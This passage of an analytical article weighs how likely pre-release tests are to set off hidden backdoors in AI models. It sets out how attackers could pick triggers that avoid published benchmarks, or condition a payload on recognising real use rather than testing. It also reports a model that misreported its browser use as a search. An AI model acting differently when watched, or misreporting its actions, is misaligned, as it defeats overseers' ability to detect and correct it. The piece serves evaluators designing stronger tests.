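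However, the researchers put the three movements into the list by hand after the first 20 steps, so the trials do not show how often a robot would make them unprompted. If it chose at random among six actions, any given three-step sequence would begin at one step in 216 on average. A run of 100 steps would have a 37 per cent chance of containing the trigger, and ten such runs would have a 99 per cent chance. A robot looking for a door doesn't move at random and has little reason to step right and then straight back. If it made these two moves after a clockwise turn once in 10,000 steps, ten runs would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing the trigger.

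An accidental activation might also be hard to recognise. Without the inserted trigger, the robots typically escaped in at least eight of ten trials. Obidov and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if the robot was still in the room after four minutes, so a robot that stopped because of the backdoor would count the same as one that got lost.

### Changes made after release

Some backdoors can't activate until a customer adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers. Its payload activates only if the image contains a trigger and the customer has adapted the model by prompt learning, an inexpensive form of customisation.

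Before adaptation, the backdoored model gave images with the trigger the attacker's label 0.10 per cent of the time in one test, the same rate as a clean model. After adaptation, the rate was close to 99 per cent on standard image tests. In the earlier formula, the attack success rate *a* is effectively zero before release, so the activation rate is also effectively zero, even if every test image contains the trigger.

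The customer's own tests can set off the backdoor, but customers often run fewer tests than developers. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains the trigger. If a developer tests 100,000 images, about 100 will contain the trigger, and the results will still look like a clean model's. A customer who then tests 500 images on the adapted model has only about a 39 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor.

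BadBone relies on the customer using prompt learning and following the supplier's recommended settings, and the attacker must roughly guess the customer's task. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its intended task, which the customer would have noticed. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

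*You Are the Trigger* cites 2026 work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning also triggers backdoors in language models. If fine-tuning alone makes a model misbehave, even a short test of the fine-tuned model is likely to expose the backdoor. BadBone's backdoor is much harder to find by accident because it requires a second condition.

Adaptation can also weaken a backdoor. When Wen and colleagues took a model with a length trigger and fine-tuned it on news classification, the attack success rate fell to about 40 per cent. In *You Are the Trigger*, further training on clean speech removed the backdoor. A result from before adaptation can therefore be wrong in either direction for the version that customers use.

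Developers can cover some of this by adapting a copy of the model as they expect customers to, then running the usual test suite on it. For a backdoor like BadBone, that raises *a* from near zero to near one if the kind of adaptation matches, but the suite must still contain the trigger.

### Conditions tied to real use

An attacker could try to make the payload appear only when the model is in real use. If the model could perfectly distinguish real use from testing, no test would set off the backdoor, whatever the test's size or subject. The model might rely on cues such as the name of a real server, a long file history or a working internet connection, without needing any general understanding of testing.

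What matters for accidental activation is the share of test inputs that the model mistakes for real use. If that share is *t*, the activation rate is

q = t·a

and *t* must be extremely small for the backdoor to survive a large suite. A model that recognised 99 per cent of tests would still mistake 1,000 inputs in 100,000 for real use. To have even odds of passing 100,000 independent tests with a reliable payload, it could mistake only about one in 144,000. An accuracy figure that sounds impressive can therefore still leave a backdoor very likely to go off.

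However, mistakes would probably cluster, because questions in the same benchmark share a format and a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose a suite consists of 100 benchmarks with 1,000 questions each, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each whole benchmark for real use. The expected number of activations is still 100, but the chance of at least one is only about 10 per cent.

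The attacker could make the trigger require stronger evidence of real use, but the backdoor would then miss many real users. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru may type exactly what a benchmark contains. If the rest of the input is also identical, no trigger based on the input can distinguish the user from the test, so the attacker must either miss that user or risk the backdoor going off during testing. Real use is easier to recognize in agent sessions, because a real company's files and tools are difficult to imitate.

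More realistic tests raise *t*. In Anthropic's audit, 163 of the roughly 1,600 scenarios began with real sessions. If a backdoored model had a one-in-50 chance of treating each of those as real use, the chance of at least one activation would be 96 per cent, assuming independence. Adding a thousand questions in a familiar benchmark format might barely change that chance.

Replaying recorded inputs is more likely to meet the trigger condition, because the model receives the same text as it did in use. If the condition holds in 10 per cent of real inputs, 30 randomly chosen recordings have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that meets it. The tester must keep the original system prompt and tool output, since removing names or shortening files could remove the cues. A recording keeps its original date, so it cannot meet a condition that began to hold only after it was made.

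Replays become less faithful once an agent acts. Its next command may differ from the recorded one, and the test computer must then produce a new response, which could reveal that this is a test. Testers can avoid this by asking for only one new step after each recorded context and inspecting the command without running it. A session with 20 model calls then provides 20 realistic inputs, although they share so much text that they count as far fewer than 20 independent ones.

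## What an attacker can learn from published test suites

The chances calculated so far are for an attacker who chose the trigger without looking at the tests. But many tests are public, and an attacker who has read them can choose a trigger that doesn't appear in them. The chance of setting off the backdoor by accident then depends mainly on test inputs the attacker hasn't seen.

For a given trigger, the expected number of activations is the sum of a public part, P, and a held-out part, H. If the attacker avoids a share v of the public part, the chance of at least one activation is

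1 − e^(−[(1 − v)P + H])

A suite with one expected activation has a 63 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. If 80 per cent of the inputs are public and the attacker picks a trigger that avoids them all, the expected number of activations falls to 0.2 and the chance falls to 18 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other triggers and other shares of held-out inputs, under the same assumption about the attacker.

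| Expected activations in the whole suite | No avoidance | 20% held out | 5% held out | 1% held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 100 | near certain | near certain | 99% | 63% |

With 0.1 expected activations or fewer, the tests would probably have missed the backdoor anyway, so an attacker gains little by avoiding the published inputs. With 100 expected activations, even a small held-out share of the inputs is usually enough to set it off. Avoidance lowers the odds most between these two levels. With ten expected activations and only 1 per cent of the inputs held out, it reduces the chance of setting off the backdoor from near certainty to about one in ten.

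The calculation assumes that activations are spread evenly over the inputs, but they may not be. If the hidden tests are agent sessions and the trigger is an error message, nearly all the activations could come from the hidden 20 per cent, and reading the public questions would barely help the attacker.

### What is public and what is held out

Anyone can download benchmarks such as DROP and MGSM, including the answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang et al.) describes HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, published with the models' outputs and the scoring programs. Testing software is often public too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released an open-source framework for running evaluations, and anyone can use the auditing tool Petri. System cards also describe a developer's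 own tests, with details such as their subjects, languages and sizes.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is partly public and partly secret. Three suppliers wrote prompts inviting dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers use the practice set to look for problems, and MLCommons grades models on the official set, which it keeps confidential. It also holds prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

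At launch, MLCommons published a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest on request. Its *Technical Users* page lists the published part as a demonstration test of 1,200 prompts. A later MLCommons page describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public and lists another 12,000 private ones for each language.

Other tests differ in how much is kept private. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by agents, has a public part for development and a private part for evaluation. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, only the live test items are private. Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranks models on undisclosed questions in its SEAL leaderboards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two private tests that OpenAI uses in its system cards, OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench.

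| Test | What outsiders can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, MGSM | Questions and answers | Nothing |
| HELM | Prompts, outputs and scoring | Some medical items |
| AILuminate | Hazard definitions and practice prompts | Official prompts, reserve prompts and details of the grader |
| *AgentFairBench* | The development part | The evaluation part |
| *M-GATE* | Method, results and sample items | Live test items |
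| SEAL | Broad task categories and method | Questions and scoring thresholds |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, MonorepoBench | Descriptions and scores | Questions and tasks |
| Audits with Petri | The tool | Transcripts, unless the tester publishes them |

### Hidden prompts from the same pool

AILuminate draws its practice and official sets from one pool, so practice results are a fair guide to official ones. But an attacker who has read the practice set can choose a trigger phrase that doesn't appear in it. That phrase will probably be rare in the official set too, so the official test is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

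Suppose a phrase occurs in 24 of the 24,000 prompts, or one in 1,000. An attacker who has read only the 1,200 demonstration prompts has a 29 per cent chance of not having seen it. If the attacker hasn't seen it, the official set will contain it about 12 or 13 times, so testing would almost certainly set off a reliable backdoor that used it as a trigger. An attacker who has read all 12,000 practice prompts has only about a 1 in 17 million chance of not having seen the phrase. A trigger that is missing from the whole practice set is therefore almost certainly much rarer than one in 1,000, and the official set may well lack it too.

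An attacker therefore learns little from a tenth of the practice set but a lot from all of it. In the opening example, the 18 per cent chance holds only if the trigger is as common in the hidden prompts as it would have been in the public ones. If both sets come from the same pool, the true chance is lower. Hidden prompts written by different people or taken from real use work better against the attacker, because the public prompts reveal less about them.

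### How avoidance differs between kinds of trigger

An attacker whose trigger is a rare string gains almost nothing from reading the tests. A random three-token trigger has about a one in ten million chance of an exact match in a suite of 10^8 tokens. If the attacker could rule out matches in 80 per cent of that text, the chance would fall to about one in 50 million, which is too small a change to affect how any tester would judge a clean result.

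Avoiding triggers that appear in public tests matters much more when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, since those tests would often have contained it. A held-out test set can still catch many of these triggers if it is large enough. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured false activation rates of about 0.1 per cent for its longest triggers. At that rate, 12,000 unseen queries of the same kind would produce about 12 activations.

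An attacker can learn a test's topics more easily than its exact phrases because a description can reveal the topics. If a system card mentions a test about elections, the attacker knows the topic without reading a single prompt. For a broad topic trigger, that description is about as useful as the prompts themselves. AILuminate's official set adds 12,000 unpublished prompts, but its 12 hazard categories are public. A narrower topic, such as one particular company, could still appear in the hidden prompts without being mentioned in the descriptions.

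Hiding the prompts does little against a date trigger, since every attacker knows that pre-release tests take place before release and can choose a later date. It matters more whether the attacker can predict the dates the tester uses. If the tester always sets the clock to 1 January 2030 and says so publicly, the attacker knows the only date to avoid. If the tester instead draws a random day from the next five years for each of 1,000 tests, the chance of hitting a particular day in that period is 42 per cent, even if the attacker has read the program that makes the draw. Truong and colleagues make a similar point about cheating on benchmarks, citing economic models in which some randomness makes an evaluation harder to game.

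### Format gives hidden tests away

If the trigger is a feature of real use, the attacker needs to know what tests look like but doesn't need their exact contents. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It recognised the two private OpenAI tests as easily as the public ones. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

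If a backdoor responded to the same signs, the hidden 20 per cent of a suite would be no more likely to set it off than the rest. The chance of an activation could fall from 63 per cent to almost nothing, even if the attacker had never seen a hidden prompt. Adding more secret questions in the same format would not raise that chance again.

However, a test can use public software without looking like a test. The UK AI Security Institute built on Petri to check whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. In Souly (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, none of the tested models could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from real deployment data. But the institute also reports that two Claude models could distinguish evaluation scenarios from deployment when asked.

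### What limits avoidance

An attacker can't avoid tests that nobody has written yet. Someone who poisons training data must do so before the developer collects it, and the developer may test the finished model months later with newer benchmarks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the harmless triggers in Gaperon, suggests that more models may come to contain unsafe web data, so this situation could become more common. Suppose half of the public inputs in the opening example are newer than the planted data. The attacker can then avoid only 40 per cent of the suite, which leaves 0.6 expected activations and a 45 per cent chance of at least one. Someone who alters the weights of a finished model can act much later and may have read nearly all the public tests.

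Near matches are hard to foresee from the trigger's wording. Lelle's two models were trained on the same citation, but one responded to other RFC numbers and the other to an opening "per". In the earlier example with invented base rates, other RFC citations produced 4.5 expected activations in 10,000 prompts, while the exact citation produced almost none. An attacker who knew only the exact wording would find nothing to avoid in the public prompts, so all 4.5 expected activations would remain.

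An attacker who supplies a finished model can run the public tests on it first, so a customer should assume that a backdoored model will pass them. In the RFC example, a customer with 20 per cent of the prompts held out would still have 0.9 expected activations from those prompts, and a 59 per cent chance of at least one. An attacker who only plants documents on the web has no model to test, and so cannot know which near matches the trained model will respond to.

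Generated tests have new wording on every run. Even if Anthropic published all of the roughly 1,600 scenarios in its audit of Opus 5, the text of the 3,200 sessions would be new, because an investigator model writes it during each session. A trigger phrase with a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the backdoor in each session would therefore keep most of its 27 per cent chance of doing so at least once across the audit. A topic trigger would lose more of its chance, because the scenarios set the subject. The investigator model also repeats some patterns in its wording from one run to the next, so changing the investigator probably adds more new wording than running the same one again.

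Red-team testers vary their wording in the same way, and they also react to what the model does. Published instructions may reveal which subjects they will test, but nobody can know in advance exactly what they will type.

If an attacker makes a self-occurring trigger rarer so that tests are less likely to include it, the trigger will also reach fewer targets. An attacker who supplies the trigger gives up almost nothing by choosing one that avoids the public tests.

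### The case for publishing tests

Keeping all test prompts secret makes it harder for attackers to choose triggers that the prompts don't contain, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. With a public benchmark, they can look for wrong answers, repeat a developer's result, notice what the questions leave out and count how often a phrase occurs. When the prompts are hidden, readers of a clean result cannot work out the base rate of a trigger and must trust whoever holds the prompts.

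*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private benchmarks shift authority to their operators, who alone control access, updates and scoring. The organisation that runs a test may also have a stake in the result. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI both ranks models and supplies training data, so its clients' training data could resemble its hidden test questions. They also report the view that hidden tests favour insiders, and that benchmark makers should instead handle leaks by continually adding new questions.

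The usual argument for keeping test questions secret is that models memorise public answers. In one comparison that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Hiding the questions also helps against backdoors, although they are a different problem from memorisation.

Keeping test questions secret is only a partial remedy, even for the problem it was meant to solve. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private held-out set addresses only one of them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers respond to benchmark scores. Hiding the test questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They treat their simulation as a source of hypotheses,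 and it did not include backdoors.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public, as the makers of the SAT, an American college entrance test, do. An attacker trying to avoid accidental activation then can't see the tests' wording but can still learn their subjects and format, so this helps mainly against phrase triggers.

Private content can also leak during testing. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send the company every prompt, and the company may keep a copy. *M-GATE* has to send its live items to some providers under their ordinary terms. An attacker inside the company could read these prompts, but one who had planted documents on the web could not. Testers who can download a model and run it on their own isolated computers don't have to send the prompts to anyone.

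An outside auditor can restore some of the lost trust. *AgentFairBench* attaches a content hash (a short code calculated from the text) to each of its profiles and lets a third party audit the private part without seeing it. An auditor with full access could also count how many hidden prompts contain a given phrase. Publishing the counts would help people judge a clean result but would also help attackers, so the auditor would have to report them in confidence or in broad ranges.

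### More hidden tests and more varied settings

Held-out test sets add prompts the attacker hasn't seen, but usually not many. Suppose a trigger goes off once in 100,000 inputs on average, and the attacker has chosen it so that nothing in a public suite of 100,000 prompts activates it. If the trigger is equally common among hidden prompts, adding 12,000 of them, the size of AILuminate's official set, gives an 11 per cent chance of an activation. It would take 100,000 hidden prompts to restore the 63 per cent chance that the public suite would have given if the attacker hadn't avoided it. Someone would have to pay for writing those prompts, guard them and replace them as they leak.

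The variety of test prompts matters as well as their number. AILuminate's prompts are single messages that companies wrote to order, and Ghosh and colleagues explain that none come from recorded conversations. Half represent a naive user and half a user with some idea of how safety rules work. A trigger that appears only in long files or later turns of a conversation would be missing from all 24,000 prompts.

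Government tests can supply other kinds of hidden inputs, but only if the developer allows the tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. If so, any hidden tests the institute had could not have set off a backdoor in that model before release.

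Varying the date, the system prompt and the kind of task takes much less work. It also still works well after the test suite is published, as long as the tester makes the random choices after the attacker has planted the backdoor. However, scores become harder to compare if each model is tested under different conditions. Testers can reduce this problem by using the same random draw for every model and publishing it only when testing is over, although they then need a new draw for the next round.

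Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much a test outside the published procedure can reveal. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, software in the cars recognised an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, which together tracked the federal procedure. The full emissions controls ran only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* relays a report that a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, first noticed that laboratory and road results differed. The EPA then stopped relying on laboratory tests alone, as NACS's *EPA Will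 Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) describes. Testing outside the published procedure is much less likely to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the model behaves normally in nearly all real use. Volkswagen's software limited the emissions controls in all normal driving, so almost any road test that measured emissions would have exposed it. The people who tested the cars also knew what to measure, while someone testing a language model may not know what the payload is.

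### Replaying real conversations

For language models, the closest substitute for testing in real use is replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a recorded ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

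Replays of private logs add wording and subjects that no test writer chose, and outsiders cannot read those logs. Replays also look much more like real use than written tests do, which matters for triggers that depend on a test's format. On all three measures of whether a model recognises or reasons about a test, the replays scored within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

Recorded conversations are less help with very rare triggers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A million replayed conversations would have only a 9.5 per cent chance of including one. If the attacker supplies the trigger, the recordings will probably lack it until the attacker has started to use it.

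The recordings leave out much real use. To protect privacy, OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who had agreed to let their data improve its models. The chat study also excluded business customers, programs that connect directly to the model and conversations with attached files, so a trigger in a company's own documents would be missing.

Even if a test sets off the backdoor, somebody must recognise the payload. Williams and colleagues used automatic graders for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and a separate automated audit to look for new ones. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A payload that appeared once in 100,000 replies could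 be much easier to miss.

Agent sessions are the hardest to replay. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the computer's responses to new commands, using about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Without this material, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The original session also helps the simulator reproduce connection failures, which matters if the trigger is an error message. But any response the simulator invents may lack the exact text that would have set off the backdoor.

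Because outside testers cannot use OpenAI's logs, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates of misbehaviour were a rough guide to those in real ChatGPT use, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. WildChat is also public, so an attacker can read it as easily as any benchmark. Any calculation of the chance of setting off a backdoor that remains once the attacker avoids public prompts should therefore count WildChat replays as public and only replays of private conversations as held out.
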